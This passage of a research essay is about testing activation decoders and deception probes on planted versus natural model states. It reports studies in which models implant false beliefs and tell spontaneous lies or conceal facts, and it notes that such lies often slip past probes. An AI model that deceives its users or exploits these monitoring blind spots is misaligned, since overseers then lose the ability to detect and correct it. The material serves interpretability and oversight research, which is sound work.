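The shuffled version therefore makes only the links new, while the fantasy version also removes the ordinary vocabulary. These are the average scores for Llama over the six facts:

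| Method | Original | Shuffled | Fantasy |
|---|---|---|---|
| LatentQA decoder | 0.33 | 0.04 | 0.00 |
| Patchscopes | 0.23 | 0.12 | 0.00 |
| Ordinary model with the text | 0.15 | 0.01 | 0.00 |

The target had learned the fantasy facts fairly well, recalling between 50% and 92% of each type when prompted directly. The Patchscopes result on the shuffled version is probably luck, because the method makes one attempt per decoder layer and counts a success if any attempt is right. An ordinary model given the same number of attempts but no activations did nearly as well.

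Li and colleagues also graded the LatentQA decoder's answers about the shuffled model against the original facts, which that model had not learned. Accuracy on countries rose from 3% to 94%. They conclude that the decoder was using its own knowledge of names. This is plausible, but the target started as an ordinary Llama, and its activations for "Mohammad Aziz" may still have encoded an association with Pakistan, which the decoder could have read correctly while missing the new one. Testing the decoder on activations from the target before fine-tuning wouldn't distinguish these explanations, since the decoder would answer "Pakistan" under either one. Running it with the name in the question and unrelated activations would show how often it can guess the country from the name alone.

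It is also uncertain whether the activations contained the new facts, because nothing in "My name is Mohammad Aziz" requires the model to recall his favourite sport. A further experiment used 200 fantasy people and at most ten possible answers per fact, so that probes could be trained. The probes averaged about 25% on 40 people held out from their training. The activations therefore probably contained some information about the facts, but not much, so the decoders' scores of zero are weaker evidence against the decoders than they seem.

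In the same experiment, Li and colleagues trained the decoder on facts about some of the fantasy people before training it to read activations. It then averaged 24% on people whose facts it had not learned. They also gave this decoder activations from an ordinary Llama that had not been trained on any of the fantasy people, using names of people whose facts the decoder had learned. It averaged 27%, although the activations contained no facts about those people. The two tests used different people, so the averages aren't strictly comparable, but the second shows that decoders can supply facts the target model never learned. Teaching a decoder the concepts in a test may therefore improve its guesses as well as its reading of activations.

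Karvonen and colleagues got better results on their own shuffled version, which used 100 people. AOs for three open models named the right fact about 14% of the time, compared with about 5% for the same models without decoder training. Accuracy was 35% for Claude Haiku 3.5, but the broader training mixture made no clear difference for that model.

These results are incomplete evidence that decoders can read new links between familiar concepts. The 5% comes from Patchscopes, which also received activations, and Karvonen and colleagues report no run without activations. Decoder training might have taught the AOs to give short, plausible answers, which would make lucky guesses more common. Many answers applied to only three to five of the 100 people, so always giving the same one of those answers would be right at most 5% of the time. Guessing probably explains only part of the 14%, and even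 less of Claude's 35%.

The target models' accuracy also depended on the format of the question. They answered more than 80% of open questions correctly but only about 55% of yes/no questions, where guessing gives 50%. On the yes/no questions, the Llama and Qwen AOs did better than the models they were reading. So when a target fails to state a fact, that is poor evidence that its activations lack that fact.

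Broader training helped the Qwen AO a lot on PersonaQA. Karvonen and colleagues kept the number of examples at 400,000 but replaced many questions and answers with exercises in predicting nearby words, and the resulting AO did better on most evaluations. A decoder can therefore improve on a concept without seeing more questions about it, so coverage involves more than the number of training questions that resemble the test.

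### Facts that contradict existing beliefs

PersonaQA facts are new, but few contradict anything a model firmly believes. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, implanted 24 false facts of varying plausibility in Llama 3.3 70B and tested how closely they came to resemble real beliefs. They compared three methods:

- **Prompting.** Claude wrote 20 system prompts asserting the fact, and the researchers kept the most convincing.
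- **Mechanistic editing.** An algorithm called AlphaEdit changed selected weights to replace one association with another.
- **SDF.** The model trained on 40,000 documents consistent with the fact, mixed with as many ordinary web pages.

They first trained a probe to distinguish true from false statements about general knowledge. An implanted fact passed if the probe classified it as true and the real fact it replaced as false. Prompting and SDF both did well, except with the most blatantly false facts.

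For the stricter test, they implanted 20 false and 20 true facts in a smaller Llama. They trained a probe on these and other facts, leaving out one at a time, and tested whether it could classify the one left out. Because the training data included both true and false implanted facts, the probe couldn't succeed just by recognising signs of implanting. The table shows the results for SDF.

| Type of false fact | Example | Did the stricter probe identify it as false? |
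|---|---|---|
| Event after the model's training data ends | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in 2025 | No, for every fact |
| Earlier event | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to LIV Golf in 2022 | No, for three of five |
| Subtle technical error | Roman concrete heals by absorbing methane | Yes |
| Blatant error | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Yes |

Plausible facts implanted by SDF therefore looked like real knowledge to a linear probe, while implausible ones remained distinguishable. But the model may still believe a fact that the probe can distinguish. Slocum and colleagues found that the probe partly used features related to hypothetical situations and to how normal a text seems. The synthetic documents also contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages did.

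Prompted facts passed the ordinary probe, but the model often abandoned them when the researchers challenged it or told it to reason from first principles. Beliefs implanted by SDF mostly survived these tests, although some of the blatant ones depended on the situation. For example, one model used the inverse cube law to solve physics problems but called it false when asked to criticise a text about it. Mechanistic editing did poorly on nearly every test.

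Slocum and colleagues also found a way to predict which facts SDF would implant successfully. They measured the probability that the original model assigned to the false answer in multiple-choice questions. The logarithm of this probability accounted for about 60% of the variation between facts on most measures (r² near 0.6). Asking the model to rate each fact's plausibility worked less well.

Their study tested probes and behaviour, not activation decoders. But a decoder usually starts as a copy of the original model, so the same probabilities give a first estimate of how strongly a planted fact conflicts with what the decoder has already learned. Implausible facts are a problem for planted tests because they are both harder to implant in the target and less likely to be the decoder's answer. If the decoder reports 350°F for the cake fact, it may be repeating what it learned before, or the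 target may never have fully learned the new fact.

Researchers can reduce this problem by adjusting the number of documents until each fact takes hold equally firmly in the target. Plausible facts usually took hold with 2,000 to 10,000 documents, and blatantly false ones needed more. However, training on more documents may leave stronger traces in the activations, so a report should include both the number of documents and the activation shift.

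How the question is asked may also matter. A decoder might detect that something about a blatantly false fact is unusual, because its representation is distinct, but still fail to name the fact. Conflict would then make "Is anything odd here?" easier to answer and "What temperature does the model believe in?" harder, but nobody seems to have tested this on decoders.

### Concepts without a word

Vocabulary is harder to vary because researchers have to find a concept that has no name. Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) instead created new words for a model in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*. They added a word to the vocabulary of Gemma-3-4B-IT and trained only the word's embedding, so that asking for an answer described by that word produced, for example, flattery. They then asked the model what the word meant.

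They checked its descriptions by using them as instructions in place of the new word. If x is the resulting score for the behaviour, the share of the gap closed is

(x − ordinary score) / (score of the training examples − ordinary score)

so 0% means no effect and 100% means the behaviour was as strong as in the examples. The table gives three of the seven concepts and the average over all seven. Gemini-2.5-Flash compiled the long descriptions from the model's answers to twelve questions.

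| Concept | New word | Long description | Best one-word synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 95% | 76% | 44% |
| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 33% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 5% |
| All seven | 92% | 83% | 39% |

The model could use a concept much better than it could name it. For refusal, a concept with an ordinary name, its synonyms included "ineffective" and "nonfunctional". Some answers seem to reflect the word's initial embedding instead of the concept learned in training. The embedding for frequent use of "like" started as a copy of the one for "single", and the model's synonyms for it were "solitary", "lone", "isolated" and "single". An activation decoder might likewise report the nearest familiar concept when the activation represents a new one.

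Some synonyms worked even though they made little sense to people. The model's synonym for a word that meant single-sentence answers was "lack". Asking Gemma for "a lack answer" cut its average response from 42.9 sentences to 15.8, and the word also shortened Gemini-2.5-Flash's answers. A judge comparing a decoder's words with a definition would mark "lack" as wrong. A test that used the decoder's words as an instruction would give "lack" partial credit, but an effect on behaviour doesn't prove that the decoder read the word from the activation.

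Most of these concepts already have ordinary words, so the experiment is weak evidence about concepts that lack one. The closest to a nameless concept was "answers that a stronger Gemini model assigns a higher probability". In that experiment, which tested control rather than description, a new word produced such answers 67% of the time, compared with 28% when the model was given examples.

The comparison with decoders is also indirect. The model received the new word as an ordinary input and could process it through every layer before describing it, whereas a decoder receives an activation from partway through another model's computation. Hewitt and colleagues therefore give a reason to expect decoders to struggle to name new concepts, and a method for scoring their attempts, but they don't estimate how much harder those concepts are to decode.

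### Raw scores and scores above the guess rate

A common concept can score well because the decoder mentions it often, as with the AOs that detected censorship without any activations. Suppose a decoder reads the right answer from the activation with probability r. Otherwise it guesses, and is right with probability g, its success rate without activations. Its raw score s and its lead over guessing are then

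s = r + (1 − r)g

s − g = r(1 − g)

In the hypothetical example below, the decoder has to say in its own words what is unusual about the model's state.

| State | Guess rate, g | Chance of reading it, r | Raw score, s | Lead over guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.20 |
| Sycophancy | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Language switching | 0.00 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

The decoder reads refusal and language switching equally well, but refusal has a much higher raw score and language switching has twice the lead. Sycophancy is the hardest of the three to read, but its raw score matches language switching's and its lead matches refusal's. Novelty therefore tends to lower the raw score, because new concepts are harder to guess. For the same reason, it raises the lead unless the new concept is also harder to read.

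Dividing the lead by the room for improvement recovers r:

r = (s − g) / (1 − g)

This gives the correct 0.40, 0.25 and 0.40 for the three states. But it assumes that the decoder guesses the same way with and without activations, and it becomes unreliable when guesses are nearly always right. With a guess rate of 0.95, a two-point error in the raw score changes the estimate of r by 40 percentage points. Test builders should therefore report s, g and the estimate of r together.

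The choice of baseline can matter more than the formula. On the original PersonaQA, the LatentQA decoder for Ministral named the right country every time, while an ordinary Ministral given the text was right only 3% of the time, so the formula would put r at 1.00. But the decoder's accuracy fell to 1% when Li and colleagues shuffled the facts, so most of its original accuracy probably came from associations between names and countries. The ordinary model scored badly largely because it refused to answer or took more than the 20 tokens allowed. A fair baseline has to answer in the decoder's style, so the decoder itself can serve as one when given activations from unrelated prompts.

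Familiarity is less of a problem in yes/no tests with equal numbers of positive and negative cases. Without activations, the decoder gives every case the same probability, so its AUC is 0.5 however common the concept is. An AUC above 0.5 may still come from text inversion, but not from a general tendency to answer "refusal". Novelty may therefore predict scores on open questions quite well but hardly predict AUC at all.

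### Where the natural states fall

The table places three anchors on the axis. The entries are judgements, mainly about AOs, and anyone building a test should replace them with measurements for the decoder they are testing.

| State | Vocabulary | Coverage | Conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | An ordinary word | Probably good: chat logs contain many refusals | Low: the decoder expects chat models to refuse harmful requests |
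| Sycophancy on Scruples | A word for the trait, but none for "the user's view changed this answer" | Probably partial: training covers personas more than hidden influence | Moderate: the written reasons never mention the user's view |
| Language switching | Words for each language, but none for the habit | Probably poor: few examples would link an English prompt to a foreign reply | High: an English prompt suggests an English reply |

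Refusal is familiar in all three respects, so a high score on an open question about it is hard to interpret without the guess rate. But familiarity doesn't guarantee a high score, since AOs trained from models that already had a quirk rarely identified that quirk. Sycophancy is less familiar than its name suggests, because a decoder may have seen the word often but had little training in recognising that a user's opinion changed an answer.

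Language switching is the closest of the three to the shuffled PersonaQA, because it connects familiar words in an unfamiliar way. A decoder might still guess some of it, since the mention of vodka in one prompt could suggest Russian. Shuffled biographies are a poor counterpart for refusal. A better one would be a planted habit that the decoder can already name and often guesses, such as refusing harmless questions about cooking, tested on matched prompts, some of which the model refuses and some of which it answers.

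## Testing whether a difficulty ranking carries over to natural states

Planting states that differ in strength, route, location and novelty shows which ones a decoder reads best. To test whether the same properties predict how well it reads anchors, the test builder has to make predictions from the planted results before scoring any anchor. Otherwise, with four properties and only a handful of anchors, the builder could easily find a property that fits the scores by chance.

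### The procedure

The test has five steps:

1. Plant states at every workable combination of the axes. A state planted by prompt has no training route, so there are three ways of planting: by prompt, by narrow fine-tuning and by fine-tuning on mixed data. With three strengths and three levels of novelty, this gives 27 combinations. Four concepts in each would make 108 states.
2. Score the decoder on these states and fit a model of its success, setting some concepts aside. Then check that the model predicts the order of the states set aside.
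3. Measure where each anchor lies on the axes. The people doing this should not know the decoder's scores, and two of them should independently rate any position that depends on judgement.
4. Write down the predicted order and the predicted scores.
5. Score the decoder on the anchors with the same protocol and compare.

The check in step 2 takes little effort and could end the project early. Szablewski and colleagues' ranking of training routes rarely carried over from one quirk to another, so the fitted model may also fail to predict new planted states. If it does, there is little point in trying it on natural ones.

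Varying the axes independently keeps their effects separate. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) does this on a small scale with arithmetic problems and simple facts. Its prompts vary whether the user's claim is correct separately from whether the reply praises the user, so praise can't be mistaken for agreement. The paper then uses more natural benchmarks, including one with long conversations in which the user's pressure is only implied.

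*Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (Wu and Wei, 2026) also offers a precedent for recording predictions before testing them. Wu and Wei trained probes on 20 models to detect properties such as sycophancy and harmful requests. They fitted a formula for the probe's error (1 minus the AUC) to the smaller models in each family and recorded a prediction for each larger model before measuring its error. The predictions were within 0.02 of the measured error in 72% of cases and within 0.05 in 97%. This is evidence that researchers can predict a detector's performance in advance, but all six datasets were artificial, so it doesn't bear on whether results carry over from planted to natural states.

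### The statistical model

For a yes/no question, let p be the decoder's AUC, treated as its probability of success. A logistic model with one term per axis is

log(p / (1 − p)) = a + b_S·S + b_R·R + b_W·W + b_N·N + c·Z

The left side is the log-odds of success, which is 0 when the decoder is guessing (p = 0.5). The constant a is the log-odds for a planted state when every other term is 0.

| Term | Value | Meaning of the coefficient |
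|---|---|---|
| S | Strength, in doublings | b_S is the change in log-odds when strength doubles |
| R | 1 for fine-tuning on mixed data, otherwise 0 | b_R is the effect of broader training |
| W | 1 if the state is in the weights, 0 if it is in context | b_W is the effect of moving the state from context into narrowly trained weights |
| N | Novelty, for example the conflict score | b_N is the effect of one more unit of novelty |
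| Z | 1 for a natural state, 0 for a planted one | c is the difference that remains when a natural and a planted state match on all four axes |

A b_S of 0.7 means doubling the strength doubles the odds of success, since e^0.7 is about 2. A negative b_N means newer concepts are harder to read. Suppose a planted state has log-odds of 1.4, which corresponds to an AUC of 0.80. If c is −0.5, a natural state at the same position has log-odds of 0.9 and an AUC of 0.71.

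Planted states can't be used to estimate c, because Z is 0 for all of them. The ranking of natural states doesn't depend on c, which shifts them all by the same amount, but predicting their scores requires an estimate of c. To test such predictions, a researcher can estimate c from all the anchors but one, predict the score of the remaining anchor, and repeat this for each anchor.

The coefficient c also includes the effects of anything the axes don't measure. For example, ordinary post-training is broader than any mixture researchers are likely to use for planting, so coding refusal as R = 1 understates the breadth of its training, and any further effect of that breadth is included in c. Measuring the variety of the training data on a continuous scale would help, but the model would still have to extrapolate.

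Using a single c means assuming that each axis has the same effect on natural states as on planted ones. Adding a term such as d·S·Z tests this assumption for strength. If b_S is 0.7 and d is −0.7, greater strength helps the decoder read planted states but makes no difference for natural ones. Six anchors are too few to estimate four such terms, so the researcher should choose one in advance.

States at the same position on the axes will still differ in difficulty, so the model needs a random term for each state. The spread of that term limits how well any ranking can work. Suppose the standard deviation is 0.5 for both the anchors' predicted log-odds and the unexplained differences between states. The correlation between predicted and actual log-odds would then be about 0.5 / √(0.5² + 0.5²), or 0.71, even with unlimited data on each anchor. Researchers can estimate this limit from the planted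 states before scoring any anchors.

### An invented example with six anchors

All the numbers in this example are invented. A decoder has read six anchors. Rank 1 is the easiest state, or the one predicted to be easiest.

| Anchor | AUC | Rank by AUC | Rank predicted from strength | Rank predicted from novelty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| B | 0.83 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| C | 0.74 | 3 | 2 | 4 |
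| D | 0.66 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| E | 0.60 | 5 | 5 | 6 |
| F | 0.55 | 6 | 6 | 5 |

Spearman's correlation measures how well two rankings agree, from −1 for exact reversal to 1 for perfect agreement. If d is the difference between an anchor's two ranks and n the number of anchors, it is

ρ = 1 − 6 · (sum of d²) / (n(n² − 1))

For strength, the squared rank differences sum to 2, so Spearman's ρ is 1 − 12/210, or 0.943. Six anchors can be ranked in 720 orders. Six of these orders agree with the scores at least this well, and another six are reversed at least as strongly, so the exact two-sided p-value is 12/720, or 0.017. For novelty, the squared rank differences sum to 6, ρ is 0.829, and the p-value is 42/720, or 0.058.

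Because the researcher tested four axes, the usual correction divides the threshold of 0.05 by four, giving 0.0125. Neither axis passes, although strength looks like a success without the correction. Only a perfect order would pass here (p = 0.003). With five anchors, even a perfect order would fail (p = 0.017). With three anchors, perfect agreement arises by chance one time in six.

The result for strength is also fragile. Without anchor A, D, E or F, ρ falls to 0.90 and p rises to 0.083.

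Researchers can avoid the correction for testing four axes by naming one main prediction in advance, the order that the full model gives when it combines all the axes. This needs only one test, at a threshold of 0.05, and the separate axes then serve only to suggest explanations. The number of anchors is still the main limit. If the true correlation were 0.6, which would be useful to an auditor, researchers would need about 21 anchors for an 80% chance of detecting it, by a standard approximation, or 28 with the correction. There are currently fewer than ten reasonable candidates.

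Adding instances of the same anchors only reduces the noise in each AUC. If anchors E and F have true AUCs of 0.60 and 0.55, a test with 50 positive and 50 negative cases for each anchor will rank them in the wrong order about 27% of the time. Separating them reliably takes around 500 positive and 500 negative cases per anchor. However, 500 refusals still count as one anchor when testing whether refusal is easier to read than sycophancy.

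Individual instances can provide more evidence about an axis that varies within an anchor. For example, a researcher could rank requests by how strong the refusal state is in each and check whether the decoder does better on the stronger ones. This would use hundreds of data points to test whether b_S holds for natural refusals. It wouldn't test whether strength explains the difference between refusal and sycophancy.

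### Probes trained on instructed lies

Researchers have already tested simpler detectors this way, most often for deception. They train a probe on lies the model was instructed to tell, then test it on lies the model tells without instruction. A probe is much less flexible than a decoder, but the instructed lies are planted states and the uninstructed ones are close to natural.

*Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (Luikham, 2026) ran the comparison in both directions with Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. Each system prompt gave a scenario and a true fact, and the user asked about the fact. In the instructed set, the prompt told the model to be honest, leave something out or make something up. In the spontaneous set, the scenario only gave the model a reason to deceive, and GPT-4.1 Mini judged whether the model had done so. The table gives the AUC of probes at layer 35.

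| Probe trained on | Tested on instructed lies | Tested on spontaneous lies |
|---|---|---|
| Instructed lies | 1.000 | 0.918 |
| Spontaneous lies | 0.999 | 0.981 |

The probe trained on instructed lies carried over quite well, scoring 0.918, though that score may be slightly high because it comes from the training position that worked best. The directions for the two kinds of lying also overlapped, with a cosine similarity of about 0.5, compared with 0.01 for chance.

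Luikham came closer to testing a ranking by training probes to sort replies into fabrication, omission and honesty. The probe trained on instructed lies recognised every instructed fabrication and omission, but only 16% of spontaneous fabrications and 39% of spontaneous omissions. A probe trained on spontaneous lies recognised 93% and 77% of these, respectively. The planted test gave no ranking to carry over, because the probe scored perfectly on both types of instructed lie. The ranking on spontaneous lies depended on the probe, with omissions easier for the one trained on instructed lies and fabrications easier for the other.

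A planted test for decoders therefore has to be hard enough for the scores to spread. An AUC of 1.000 has infinite log-odds, so the logistic model can't estimate how much two states with that score differ in difficulty. The instructed probe also classified 99.5% of honest replies correctly, which suggests that it tended to label replies "honest" and that a misplaced threshold caused part of its failure.

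Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, found a much larger drop. Their scenarios contain a sensitive fact that the model may disclose or conceal. They trained some probes on replies written in advance by people or other models, and others on replies from the Llama model under study. The overall AUC was 0.94 for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.98 for Llama-3.3-70B.

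These averages concealed a failure. Most deceptive replies came from prompts with an added instruction to deceive, and only 9% of them (8B) and 4% (70B) were spontaneous. On instructed lies, the probes ranked the deceptive reply above the truthful one for the same scenario in 90% to 100% of cases. For spontaneous lies, the figures were close to guessing:

| Model | Probe trained on the model's own replies | Probe trained on replies written in advance |
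|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.61 | 0.54 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.72 | 0.53 |

At the threshold the researchers used in practice, the probes flagged 9% of spontaneous lies in the smaller model and 2% in the larger one. Averaging a decoder's scores over many planted states and a few natural ones could hide a similar failure, so a benchmark should report the two separately.

The drop may not be entirely due to the lies being spontaneous. Hollinsworth and colleagues point out that these lies are also subtle and often work by euphemism or selective framing. In one case, an AI that screens shipments has let through explosives disguised as religious artifacts. The reply labelled deceptive admits this in nearly the same words as the truthful reply, and the probe scored the two within 0.01 of each other. In the logistic model, the drop could come from low strength (S) instead of naturalness (c). It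 could also come from labels that are barely right. The data can't distinguish these explanations without a measurement of strength.

The two studies also found drops of different sizes, probably because Luikham filtered the spontaneous replies for clearer labels and scored them across all their tokens, whereas Hollinsworth and colleagues read one token at the end. Whatever the reason, states called "spontaneous" differ greatly in difficulty, so one natural anchor can't represent them all.

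Training on text that the model did not write causes a separate problem. Hollinsworth and colleagues applied a probe trained on prewritten replies to the smaller model's own replies. With the threshold set to catch nearly all lies, the probe flagged more than half of the truthful replies. The problem is milder for Activation Oracles. When Bauer and colleagues replaced the web text in an AO's training with the target model's own reasoning, its chance-adjusted score rose by only 0.03. Planted tests should still use text that the target model wrote, because natural states occur in such text.

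### A ranking that partly carried over

The nearest precedent for a ranking carrying over concerns how much training data a probe needs. Checkervarty (2026), in *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs*, trained probes to detect high-stakes situations, replies that could harm someone and replies that follow the user's instruction. Four language models generated the training conversations, and comparison probes used conversations from existing datasets. One measurement trained a probe on one kind of conversation and tested it on the other kinds covered by the same concept. These are the median AUCs:

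| Concept | Generated conversations | Real conversations |
|---|---|---|
| High stakes | 0.98 | 0.87 |
| Harmful replies | 0.86 | 0.75 |
| Following instructions | 0.80 | 0.59 |

The order is the same in both columns, but the scores fall by 0.11 to 0.21. A negative c would produce this pattern if the axes still rank the states correctly. But there are only three concepts, as Checkervarty acknowledges, so the orders would match by chance one time in six.

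In another measurement from the same study, the rankings from generated and real conversations agree less well. Cutting the training set to 80 generated conversations lowered AUC by about 0.02 on average for the high-stakes probes, 0.03 for the harmful-reply probes and 0.13 for the instruction probes. With real conversations, the losses were 0.06, 0.02 and 0.18. The instruction probes lost the most in both cases, but the other two swapped places. Some of the "real" conversations are also partly artificial, with template refusals or replies rewritten by a language model.

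The concept and the test set together accounted for 42% to 45% of the variation in how much data a probe needed, while the generating model, the probed model and the detail of the prompt together accounted for less than 10%. If decoders behave similarly, a researcher with a limited budget should add anchors before adding new ways to generate existing ones. The AUCs in the table ranked the concepts but did not predict which test sets within a concept would need more data. A ranking that works between anchors may therefore not help predict which individual refusals a decoder will read well.

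### How the comparison can go wrong

The anchors may all lie at one level of an axis. This is already the case for context and weights. Every natural state considered so far depends on the weights, so W is 1 for all of them and predicts no order. Researchers can check for this before running the decoder by looking at how much the anchors' positions vary. If the positions don't vary, they can look for anchors elsewhere on the axis or use a finer measure, such as how much the decoder's score depends on the trigger. If neither is possible, they should report that they did not test the axis.

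Difficulty axes can also be correlated. In the invented example, the rankings by strength and novelty have a correlation of 0.66, so six anchors are too few to tell which one is responsible. When this happens, the coefficients for both axes have wide intervals and change a lot when the researcher leaves out one anchor. Planted states can have the same problem. Deshpande, Giyahchi and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering for Synthetic Data Generation*, found that stronger steering consistently made a model's replies less varied. They trained text classifiers on these replies and tested them on the original datasets. Only 41 of 136 steering settings gave better classifiers than ordinary prompting, and in the main example moderate steering worked best. A planted test meant to vary only the steering strength therefore also varies the diversity of the text. The best remedy is to leave the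 text unchanged when planting, and to look for pairs of anchors that differ on one axis and match on the others.

Researchers may choose anchors because they are easy to label, which favours strong states and states that leave evidence in the text. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) describes this problem for labels based on a model's written reasoning. These labels are clear when the model writes that it intends to deceive, but they count all unwritten deception as honest, so a detector that recognises only the written kind would get a perfect score. With a decoder, the warning sign is that a text-only reader ranks the anchors in the same order. The researcher should then repeat the comparison using identical-token pairs, and include some anchors with weaker labels, reported separately.

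Wrong labels lower a decoder's apparent score, and they do so more for some anchors than for others. If a share e of the labels is wrong at random, equally often for positive and negative cases, a true AUC of A appears as

observed AUC = 0.5 + (1 − 2e)(A − 0.5)

In Luikham's study, the judge agreed with a human rater on 85% of fabrication labels and 82% of omission labels. If every disagreement were the judge's mistake, e would be about 0.15 for fabrication, and a true AUC of 0.90 would appear as 0.78. In the invented example, label errors alone would drop anchor A from first place to second. Researchers can estimate e by checking a sample of labels by hand, then solve the formula for the true AUC. This works only for random mistakes, and Luikham's judge made systematic ones, such as marking a reply as an omission because it left out details the user did not need.

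Sometimes the label describes the wrong state. Smith and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Pro a benchmark prompt in which a secret service agent has to answer the President about a security breach. The model lied, but it surrounded the lie with stage directions about its posture and voice. It was probably writing fiction, and a decoder that reported "the model is playing a role" would get no credit even if it was right. Collecting more cases doesn't correct the label, so the researcher has to test what the model takes the situation to be, for instance by changing the prompt and checking whether the behaviour changes as the label implies.

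Finally, a ranking may hold for only one decoder. Bauer and colleagues gave AOs activations from five neighbouring layers instead of one, and the largest improvement was on tasks that compare a fine-tuned model with its original. A change to the decoder can therefore help with some kinds of states more than others and change their difficulty ranking. Results from probes suggest similar caution. Wu and Wei found that the same formula fitted every model family, but with very different constants. Doubling a model's size multiplied the probe's error by 0.76 in one family and by 0.93 in another. Bajwa and Poesio found that the best way to pool activations across tokens depended on the behaviour.

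The remedy is to run several decoders on several target models and compare the difficulty rankings. Three decoders tested on the same six anchors still count as six anchors, not 18, because a state that is unusually easy for one decoder is likely to be easy for the others. The labels also have to be remade for each model. Smith and colleagues describe a test in which a model is supposed to give a wrong answer to mislead a user who wants a bioweapon. Gemma 3 27B often gave the wrong answer but told the user it was doing so deliberately, so the label "deceptive" hardly applies to those answers.

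### Conclusions from each possible result

The table assumes at least six anchors that differ on the axes and have checked labels. "Small" means the whole confidence interval for c is close to 0, because a wide interval that includes 0 is also compatible with a large gap.

| Result | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| The model fails to predict new planted states | The axes don't capture difficulty even among planted states, so the test can't say anything about natural ones |
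| The anchors come in the predicted order, and c is small | For this decoder, planted results predict both which natural states are easier and roughly how well it reads them |
| The anchors come in the predicted order, and c is clearly negative | An auditor can use the ranking, but has to lower the predicted scores by the measured gap |
| The order is wrong, and c is small | Planted results predict the average score on natural states, but not which answers deserve more trust |
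| The order is wrong, and c is clearly negative | Planted results are a poor guide to natural states, and the decoder needs testing on natural states directly |
| A text-only reader gives the same order, which disappears on identical-token pairs | The ranking reflects how visible each state is in the text |
| The order holds for one decoder and fails for others | The ranking is usable with that decoder, and each new decoder needs its own test |
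| The order depends on a single anchor | The result is a reason to find more anchors, and too weak to guide an audit |
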